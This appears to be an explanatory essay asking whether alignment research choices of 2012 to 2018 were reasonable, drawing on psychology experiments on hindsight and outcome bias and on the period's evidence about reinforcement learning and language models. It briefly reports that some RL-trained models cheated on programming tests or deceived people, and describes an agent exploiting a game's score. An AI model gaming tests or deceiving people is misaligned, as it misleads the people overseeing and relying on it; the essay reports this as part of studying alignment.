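# Hindsight bias in judging early AI alignment research: were the bets of 2012 to 2018 reasonable?

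## What does it mean to judge a research choice apart from its result?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Few people did it between 2012 and 2018, and they had to choose their topics without knowing what kind of advanced AI would come first. Many studied agents that learn from reward, mostly in games and simulated worlds. Others worked on the mathematics of ideal reasoners, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, later became the leading systems.

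Some people in the field now call the early work misdirected. The harshest critics say that theorists spent years on imaginary machines, some with unlimited computing power, and that alignment research didn't deal with real systems until people began to experiment on neural networks. By contrast, Richard Ngo, who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that the concepts of the early alignment community have turned out to describe language models better than those of mainstream machine learning. One of his examples is situational awareness, meaning a system's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Another is giving an AI an instruction in plain language. Many machine-learning researchers of the time saw this as close to a category mistake, because they thought of a designer as setting an agent's goal by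 writing a reward function.

Both camps argue from how things turned out. Whether the choices were reasonable when people made them is a separate question, and we need some terms to distinguish the two.

### The two programmes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, usually called an agent, by rewarding the results of its actions. The agent isn't shown the right action. It tries something, gets a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This creates a problem for alignment when the score rewards behaviour the designer didn't intend. If an agent is scored on points in a racing game, and circling one corner forever earns more points than finishing the race, it will learn to circle. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls the general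 version of this the "agent alignment problem", the problem of how to create agents that behave as the user intends when the user understands the task only implicitly and so cannot write down a suitable reward. The paper proposes learning the reward from interaction with the user, then training the agent on that reward.

A language model is a neural network that learns first to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and much of that further training is itself RL. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, described in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. People look at several answers from the model and pick the one they prefer, and their preferences become the training signal. So the categories "RL agent" and "language model"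 overlap. But many researchers of the 2010s had in mind an agent that started from nothing and learned everything by reward, whereas a language model has already absorbed a large part of the written record before RL begins.

Formal agent theory is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would work. MIRI called its programme "agent foundations". One typical problem is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove. Another is how an agent could justifiably trust a smarter successor whose reasoning it cannot follow in detail. This work does not depend on any particular computer system, and its researchers did not claim to be describing one.

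On the RL side, the turn towards practical machine learning came around 2016. Ngo's *What just happened* (2026) traces RLHF from agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments to a series of papers on language models that ended with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. ChatGPT then used ideas and techniques from that project. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls RLHF the de facto standard for aligning language models with human preferences. Inverse RL, the older idea of inferring a reward function from behaviour instead of writing one by hand, has also been applied to language models, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews alignment methods from that perspective.

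MIRI's path was less direct, and its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives the dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Formal agent theory became a main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 most of the effort went into new, engineering-heavy projects, and in December 2020 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was writing about the projects begun in 2017, not about formal agent theory, and MIRI went on supporting the older programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it put policy and public communication first.

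The programmes also shared people. Leike wrote his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent, and then studied RL agents at DeepMind. In 2021 he became head of alignment at OpenAI, where the systems to be aligned were language models.

### A good bet that usually loses

Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a 20% chance of paying $10. The expected return is 0.2 × $10 = $2, twice the price, so anyone who can afford to lose $1 should buy it. The buyer will still win nothing four times out of five. Even someone who buys ten tickets in separate draws has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of winning nothing.

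Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information and options available when the person made it. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has an expected return of 2, but usually wins nothing. Judged *ex ante*, from before the draw, the ticket is a good buy. Judged *ex post*, from after the draw, it has usually lost the buyer 1. Both descriptions are true, but it is a mistake to use the ex post result to decide whether buying the ticket was a good choice.

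Psychologists have measured two ways of making that mistake. Hindsight bias is overestimating how predictable an outcome was after learning what it was. An onlooker who sees the ticket lose and says that its chances were never better than 5% has this bias. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. An onlooker with this bias may agree that the chance was 20% and still mark the buyer down for losing. The difference matters because hindsight bias can spoil an otherwise sound judgement. The ticket breaks even at a 10% chance of winning, so a careful person who remembers the chance as 5% will correctly calculate an expected return of half its price and conclude that buying it was a bad decision.

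"Information available" covers the evidence the buyer had and anything the buyer could easily have found out, which may differ from what the buyer believed. If a buyer wishfully puts the ticket's chance of winning at 60%, the evidence supports the purchase but not the buyer's reason for it. Now suppose that for 0.1 anyone could learn in advance whether the ticket would win. Paying the 0.1 and buying only a winner yields 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 = 1.7 on average, against a profit of 1 for buying blind. Buying blind still beats doing nothing, but it is no longer the best choice. Nor is buying this ticket the best choice if a better one is on sale at the next counter. A researcher who could have learned a lot by spending a month on a rival approach, and never did, can be criticized on the same grounds whatever happened afterwards.

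Unlike the ticket, research has no published odds. In 2015 one sensible person might have put the chance that a given approach would lead to advanced AI at 5%, and another at 40%, and the value of success was just as uncertain. Judging the quality of a decision therefore means working out the range of estimates that the evidence of the time allowed.

A fair judgement also depends on when the evidence was written down. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post of 5 December 2022, Leike recalls that a few years earlier the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks, had seemed to run through RL agents trained from scratch in games and multi-agent worlds. His account is useful because he was there, but he wrote it five days after the release of ChatGPT, and hindsight bias distorts memory. The 2018 paper on reward modelling is better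 evidence of what he and his colleagues thought at the time. A December 2019 podcast interview with him by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, also helps a little. One segment is titled "Can deep reinforcement learning get us to AGI?", which suggests that the question was still open.

### Four questions

Arguments about old research tend to conflate four questions: whether the topic was well chosen, whether the work was well done, whether it proved useful, and whether the researcher deserves credit. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

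In an invented case from plant breeding, two fungi threaten a country's wheat. Experts give the brown one an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and the yellow one 20%. Forty laboratories are working on the brown fungus and none on the yellow. Marta chooses the yellow one, works on it carefully for eight years, and breeds a resistant variety. The yellow fungus never arrives, so her variety saves no harvests. She still chose her topic well, because the country faced a one-in-five chance of an epidemic with no defence, and her work was excellent.

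Pavel sets up the forty-first laboratory on the brown fungus because the grant form is shorter. He mixes up his seed trays, and one of the mislabelled plants happens to resist the fungus. The fungus arrives when expected, and within a few years farmers everywhere are planting Pavel's wheat. It feeds millions of people, even though he chose the project for a poor reason and his work was sloppy.

Whether Marta or Pavel deserves the credit depends on what the credit is for. A prize for harvests saved has to go to Pavel, but a director deciding whom to trust with the next ten years' budget should choose Marta.

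Whether research counts as useful can also change over time. If another breeder finds in year fifteen that Marta's method for screening seedlings works on a third fungus, her research becomes useful after all, but that doesn't make her decision in year one any better.

Alignment research has similarly complicated cases. RLHF came out of work on agents in toy environments, which, by Leike's later account, looked like the path to AGI at the time. Progress took a different path, but the method proved useful anyway. Concern about agents has since returned. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that RL "became a much bigger deal" in the intervening years, raising the question of whether models would become agentic, learn to pursue unintended goals, and deceive people. Some early models with heavy RL training did cheat on programming tests or show high rates of deception, though he reports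 that fairly simple measures brought large improvements during 2025. Someone judging the usefulness of research on RL agents in early 2023 might well have rated it lower than someone judging it today.

Whether a method was useful also depends on what it was meant to achieve. In a 2022 post, Leike presented RLHF as part of a promising plan for alignment. Ngo thinks that a far-sighted researcher who cared only about making AI more capable would have done very similar work, and that the launch of ChatGPT sped up AI development enormously. Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of RLHF, has replied to this line of criticism that the method was not very important to ChatGPT. None of them disputes that RLHF works, but they disagree about whether its effects served the purpose for which alignment researchers chose it.

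Christiano is also the clearest case of a forecast and a research choice that need to be judged separately. He used the phrase "prosaic AI" for advanced AI built by scaling known methods, with no new insight into intelligence, and argued that alignment researchers should prepare for it. Ngo grants that events have vindicated the forecast, but he does not think Christiano managed to build a defensible research strategy on it. One can reject Ngo's verdict on the strategy and still accept the distinction, since knowing what kind of AI is coming doesn't tell anyone how to align it.

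MIRI's judgement of its own work should be read the same way. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI was comparing results with what was needed. Its judgement applies to people who studied language models as well as those who studied ideal reasoners, and it doesn't settle whether formal agent theory was a sensible choice in 2013.

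### One researcher and a whole field

The charge that early alignment research was misdirected can apply to individual researchers or to the whole field, and a field's division of effort can be hard to defend even when each researcher chose reasonably. Suppose ten researchers face two approaches to AI, one with a 70% chance of leading to advanced AI and the other with a 30% chance, and that work on the losing approach will be worthless. Each researcher, deciding alone, can reasonably prefer the likelier approach. If all ten choose it, there is a 30% chance that the field will have nothing to offer when advanced AI arrives. The tenth person on the likelier approach would probably also add less than the first person on the neglected one.

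Conversely, a field may do well to have one or two people on an approach with a 10% chance of success, even if they drifted into it for no good reason. They may also have good personal reasons for choosing it. A gifted logician who dislikes programming, for example, gives up far less by choosing theory than a gifted engineer does.

The two charges call for different evidence. To decide whether a particular member of MIRI chose badly in 2014, we would want to know that person's skills, alternatives and reasons. To decide whether the field chose badly, we would want to count the people and money behind each approach. The charge against the field would also apply to its funders.

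## How much does knowing the outcome distort judgement of a past decision?

Psychologists have run experiments on hindsight bias since the early 1970s. In one of the founding papers, Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students at two Israeli universities read a short passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. That campaign could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a closing sentence saying how the event ended. Each group was given a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

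Fischhoff had students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate how likely each outcome had been. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the average estimate was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, most with 80 to 100 students. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending rated it more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

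A shift of that size can reverse the judgement of a decision. It would cut the lottery ticket's estimated chance of winning from 20% to 9.2%, just below the break-even point.

Raising an estimate after seeing the result isn't always a mistake, because a result can be evidence of how likely it was. But Fischhoff also ran two experiments that had a right answer. He asked 80 students to respond as they would have without knowing the ending, and 94 others to guess how uninformed students had responded. Both groups still rated the reported ending as more likely than uninformed students did, by 9.2 points in one experiment and 8.7 in the other, so trying to set the outcome aside hardly helped.

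Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who weren't given an ending rated this fact 4.3, and students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8. Anyone who reads AI papers from 2015 today runs the same risk, because early results on text seem more important once we know that systems trained on text came to lead.

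Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, also lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Seda's team, which had registered its plan in advance, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Three attempts don't settle the matter, but they are a reason not to treat ten points as a constant. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the effect when it says that people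 "vastly overestimate" how predictable a known answer was.

### Misremembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memory of their own predictions. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, about 120 of them filled in the form again without advance warning, trying to reproduce their original numbers. They also marked which events they thought had happened.

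For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, which could easily be chance.

Some of the errors were large. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their results, students who had given an event a 20% chance, and later believed it had happened, remembered giving it about 61%. Some points on that line rest on five or fewer answers, so the exact figure means little. Still, the students had forgotten most of their surprises. They believed that a tenth of the events they had first rated as impossible had happened, but that very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had. The CIA's Center for the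 Study of Intelligence thinks this fits the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

Students who had made forecasts showed about as much hindsight bias when recalling them as students who had made none and only later estimated what they would have said. So a researcher who wrote down a forecast in 2015 needs to look it up rather than rely on memory.

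### Three levels of hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement. A researcher who gave language models a 15% chance in 2016 but now recalls saying 35% has made this mistake, and an old email could expose it. Inevitability is the belief that things had to happen as they did. The researcher might say that a language model was bound to come first because so much text was online and computing was so cheap. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome oneself, as when a critic claims to have known in 2015 that game-playing agents were a dead end. That claim is very hard to check if the critic wrote nothing down at the time.

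A person can show hindsight bias at one level and not another. Someone who correctly remembers giving a 15% forecast may still think that the result was inevitable and that they were blind not to see it. Roese and Vohs admit that there is little evidence on how the levels connect, but they argue that different factors affect each one. A coherent story makes the result seem more inevitable, while self-esteem mainly affects how foreseeable it seems. The direction of that second effect seems to depend on a person's role. After a disappointment, people who were in control tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to claim that they did. If that holds for research, those who made a disappointing bet will understate how foreseeable the result was and onlookers will overstate it.

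Hindsight bias can reverse when an outcome is surprising enough, so that people underestimate how predictable it was. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment about a fictional battle in which some participants read that one army had better discipline and then that it had lost. These participants thought that an uninformed reader would have expected the disciplined army to win, but they overestimated this effect and put the chance of the real result lower than uninformed readers did.

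### The same decision with two endings

Outcome bias is harder to isolate, because someone who sees a bad result may also change their mind about the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) avoided this problem in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people the odds.

In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. He could expect ten more years without surgery, and an average of 13.8 with it (a 92% chance of about fifteen), with less pain. Someone who dreads an early death might still have refused. But the risk was the same in both versions, so a judge should rate the decision the same in both, however much weight they give that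 risk.

Twenty undergraduates rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3, where 1 meant that it was correct but the opposite would also be reasonable, and 0 meant that both choices were equally good. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, although those seven had shown the bias.

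The students had seen both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore showed each participant only one ending. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 692 people from an online labour market.

| Who chose surgery | Study | Rating after success | Rating after death | d |
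|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988, 20 students | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Physician | 2023, 345 people | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1988, 20 students | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Patient | 2023, 347 people | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The two sets of d values come from different designs and aren't strictly comparable, but the replication clearly found a large bias. The procedure may have made it larger, because participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they rated the decision. This drew their attention to the fact they should have ignored. Every participant also learned an outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

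Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly reverses this.) Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64), though with such a small group the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

Two of Baron and Hershey's other experiments come closer to research choices. In one, 40 students judged choices about gambles, including one between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave a man who took the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the rejected option also affected their ratings. A man who took the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. In the same way, a critic may mark down work on game-playing agents because language models did well, even if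 the work went as its authors hoped.

In the other experiment, which was about trust, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some versions the classmate drew first from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, but not after a red card. The classmate who lost both draws had therefore chosen better than the one who won both. Yet of the 29 students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and only one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. A funder who backs whoever succeeded last time could make the same mistake.

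### Does outcome bias run through hindsight bias?

The heart case suggests that outcome bias is not only a product of hindsight bias, since everyone knew that the risk was 8% and the outcome still affected their judgements. Agreeing on the original odds may therefore not remove it. But Baron and Hershey thought that the two biases could work together in ordinary life, because a bad result makes failure seem to have been more likely, which makes the decision seem worse.

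Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, tested whether a good outcome makes a decision look better because the outcome comes to seem foreseeable. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked people in Britain and Germany how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable the result was, and how good the International Olympic Committee's decision to choose London had been. Among the 282 usable responses, people who rated the Games as more successful also rated the decision higher, with a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. People who found a good result more foreseeable also rated the decision higher, but this link was weaker and largely separate. Foreseeability accounted for almost none of the effect of success on ratings of the decision.

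The correlation could exist without any outcome bias, because people who had always liked the choice of London may have enjoyed the Games more for that reason. Blank and colleagues also collected no forecasts beforehand, so they could measure how foreseeable the result seemed but not how much that impression had changed.

In the poster *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues reanalysed three sets of data, each from 79 to 121 people. The cases were a couple who invested their life savings, a social worker who didn't report possible child abuse, and a gun-control law. In all three, the outcome had a large direct effect on how people rated the decision. Changes in how likely people thought the outcome had been explained none of the outcome's effect in the investment case and a small part of it in the gun-law case. For the social worker, the poster gives contradictory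 results, with none of the effect explained this way in one panel and part of it in the summary.

Quinn and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, on judgements of negligence in a murder case, in which foreseeability did help to explain the effect. Negligence depends on what a person should have foreseen, so hindsight can distort these judgements more. The complaint that alignment researchers should have seen language models coming is closer to a charge of negligence than to a rating of a physician who knew the odds, and it is probably vulnerable to both biases.

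Some of the direct effect may come from the word "decision", which can mean the reasoning or the whole episode, including the result. Blank and colleagues point out that people naturally say ordering the fish was "a good decision" when the fish was delicious. Similarly, a critic who calls formal agent theory a bad bet may mean only that it didn't succeed.

### How far the findings carry over

None of these experiments tested judgements of alignment research. Most participants were students or online workers who spent a few minutes on a short case with a clear ending, and in the outcome-bias experiments they usually knew the exact odds. Someone judging a research choice of 2014 has to estimate the odds, may have a reputation at stake, and is looking at an outcome that could still change. These differences could make the distortion larger or smaller, so we can't apply a standard correction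 to a critic's estimate. Some bets really were bad, and a critic biased by knowing the outcome can still be right about them.

The closest evidence comes from peer review. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent reviewers invented manuscripts in two versions, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other no effect. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. But journals may have their own reasons for preferring positive results, and the reviewers weren't judging whether the topic had been worth choosing.

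### What reduces the distortion

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. According to Bernstein and colleagues, people still show the bias after researchers have told them about it and asked them to avoid it. The bias disappears when people learn that the reported outcome was false, but that doesn't help with judging an outcome that really happened.

Considering how things could have gone otherwise can reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, though some bias remained. The method has also worked in studies of auditing, legal judgement and political analysis. It works best with two or three alternatives. People who have to produce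 ten find it hard, and may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

Someone judging the early alignment bets could, for example, write down how agents trained in simulated worlds might have become useful first, and how progress on language models might have stalled. This makes other outcomes easier to imagine, but judging how probable they were requires evidence from the period.

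Expertise is a less dependable safeguard. A 1991 meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts, but a 2004 meta-analysis with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise found no relation between expertise and the bias. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise alone gives no general protection. A machine-learning researcher looking back on machine learning therefore needs the same precautions as anyone else.

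Outcome bias needs a different remedy, because people who agree about the odds can still judge a decision by its result. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced the bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a verdict. Aiyer's team also recommends outcome blinding in research, which means judging a study's question and methods without seeing its results. Anyone who judges a 2015 research plan today already knows about the rise of language models, so the closest thing we have to a blind judgement is the written assessments of people who reviewed such plans at the time.

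## What could people know in 2012 to 2018 about which kind of AI would win?

Researchers choosing an alignment topic in these years did not know whether deep learning, which means training large neural networks with many layers, would be enough for advanced AI without some new insight into intelligence. They also did not know whether the first powerful systems would be agents that learn from rewards or models that predict text, or how soon those systems would come. Several researchers were right about one of these questions and wrong about another.

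### 2012 and 2013: neural networks that see

In the autumn of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a yearly contest for programs that label photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up. Other groups soon switched to neural networks. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), error rates in the contest fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

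AlexNet was good evidence that a big network with enough data and computing power could beat methods that experts had refined by hand. But it learned from more than a million pictures that people had labelled, and it only named what was in a photograph, so it wasn't evidence about whether agents or text predictors would come first.

A few weeks later, in November 2012, two philosophers began asking experts which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the answers, which they collected until mid-2013, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. People could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and they ticked almost five on average.

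Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine separate modules for memory, planning and so on) and algorithms taken from neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Today's language models depend on these last three, but the published figures don't show how many people ticked all three. Almost a third (32.5%) ticked "other methods currently completely unknown", and 17.8% thought no method would ever contribute.

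Neither RL nor language modelling was on the list, so the survey doesn't show which of the two experts preferred. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list, which they included partly to get people thinking before they gave dates. The sample was also unusual, because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence. As Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, only 29 came from leading AI experts, whom Müller and Bostrom had drawn from a list of the hundred most cited authors. Still, the spread of answers makes it hard to argue that informed people in 2013 should have seen neural networks as the obvious winner.

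The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Among the most-cited authors, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

### 2013 to 2016: agents that play

In December 2013 DeepMind, then a small London company, presented a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, its network estimated how many points would follow, and the program usually chose the move with the highest estimate. Each game needed a freshly trained network, but the learning method stayed the same. By 2015 the program beat professional game testers on 47% of the games, after hundreds of hours of play on each. It struggled with games such as *Frostbite*, where a player has to plan through several smaller goals.

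This was the first widely noticed sign that deep learning could train systems to act as well as to label data. It also fitted a common picture of intelligence, in which a creature perceives the world, acts on it and learns from the consequences.

AlphaGo, another DeepMind system, made a much bigger impression in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. It had first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) says AlphaGo practiced on perhaps a hundred million games, compared with about 50,000 in Lee's lifetime.

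OpenAI, founded in December 2015, also made agents a priority. In April 2016 it released Gym, a toolkit for developing and comparing RL algorithms. That December it released Universe, a collection of a thousand games and browser tasks in which an agent looked at the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and thought this "would be a major step towards general intelligence". On the same day Jack Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI*, wrote that the new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Clark had worked on Universe and was announcing it, so he had a reason to promote it, but he knew he was contradicting the received wisdom that data was the crucial input.

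OpenAI also described the approach's weakness clearly. Agents started from nothing, would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", and couldn't carry what they learned in one game over to the next. AlphaGo couldn't learn a new board game from an explanation of the rules. OpenAI's remedy was to give agents a wider range of environments. The announcement didn't propose having agents read about the world first, which is the remedy that later worked.

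A reader today can find clues in OpenAI's 2016 announcement that RL might not win. For example, RL failed on some browser tasks because the agent rarely found a reward, while a network that copied human demonstrations succeeded. That result looks significant now that we know how much language models gain from copying human writing. In 2016 it was one remark among many, and OpenAI treated demonstrations as a way to give an agent a good start before training it with RL.

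DeepMind seems to have focused even more on agents. Richard Ngo, who worked there until 2020, told the physicist Steve Hsu in a podcast interview that he was struck by how little language work the company did. He thinks its leaders believed that intelligence required "grounded, embodied data", meaning experience of acting in a world. He was speaking from memory, but his account matches what DeepMind was publishing.

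### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied (21%). They asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, but not which approach would win. The answers show whether researchers expected AI to master games well before language tasks.

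| Milestone | Median forecast, in years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| Beat the best players of *StarCraft II* | 6 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 7.2 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 8.8 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 17.6 |
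| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

The researchers expected AI to succeed first at poker and *StarCraft*, then at essays and simple programming only a few years later, and at Go with human amounts of practice well after essays. So they didn't see language as a distant problem that AI would solve only after mastering games. However, only 24 to 46 people answered each question, and a forecast that AI will write essays by 2026 doesn't imply that essay-writing systems will become the basis for everything else.

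The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within 9 years, and a 50% chance within 45, that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, so we'd expect later dates. The forecasts depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could take over every occupation, which is logically almost the same question, and the 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122. Someone choosing a research topic in 2016 could find expert support for planning on ten years or on a hundred.

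### 2017 and 2018: evidence for both routes

The first striking result for text prediction came in April 2017. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. What a reviewer writes next depends on whether they liked the product, and a single unit in the network tracked this almost perfectly. A simple classifier using the network's learned features scored 91.8% on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, against a previous best of 90.2%, and could match older systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

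This suggested that a network could learn things from prediction that nobody had set out to teach it. But the result covered one narrow skill, on a small dataset similar to the training text. The general method also predated this result. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), the accompanying paper, credits Dai and Le with proposing in 2015 that a network first learn from unlabelled text and then train further on a particular task.

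Two months later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. Earlier networks mostly processed text one word at a time and carried a summary forward, which made it hard to connect words that were far apart. A transformer can use any earlier word directly, and it learns how much weight to give each one. It was also easier to train on many processors at once. But the researchers presented it as a better way to translate, and a reader in 2017 could think it was good work without concluding that it would lead to general AI.

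That December, DeepMind published the most impressive RL result so far. Its program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, with no human games to imitate, and beat the strongest existing programs at all three. This seemed to show that a good enough learner didn't need human data. The weak point in this argument is that board games, unlike most jobs, have a clear winner and exact rules that a computer can simulate millions of times.

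Then, in June 2018, OpenAI published two results within about two weeks of each other.

The first was GPT-1, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained it to maximise

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is a word or piece of a word and P is the probability that the model gives it after seeing the k pieces before it. In other words, the model improves by being less surprised by each next word. They then trained the same model a little further on each of a range of tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 datasets, often ahead of systems designed for that one task. When it had to choose the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5% against a previous best of 77.6%.

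The model also showed some ability on tasks without further training, and this ability grew as it got better at prediction. OpenAI said that performance was still often quite low, and that a very simple older method did better on question answering. Training had taken a month on a single machine with eight GPUs, the graphics chips used for neural networks, so OpenAI saw "significant room for improvement" from more computing power and data. It also warned that text gives an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate picture of the world, and that the model could fail in surprising ways.

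The other result was OpenAI Five, a team of five RL agents that beat amateur teams at *Dota 2*, a complicated battle game that lasts most of an hour. The agents played the equivalent of 180 years of games against themselves every day, on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* quotes OpenAI's team concluding that RL could achieve long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". In a blog post that week, Irpan (2018) also found it interesting that a standard RL algorithm was good enough at this scale, and was most surprised by how far ahead the agents could plan.

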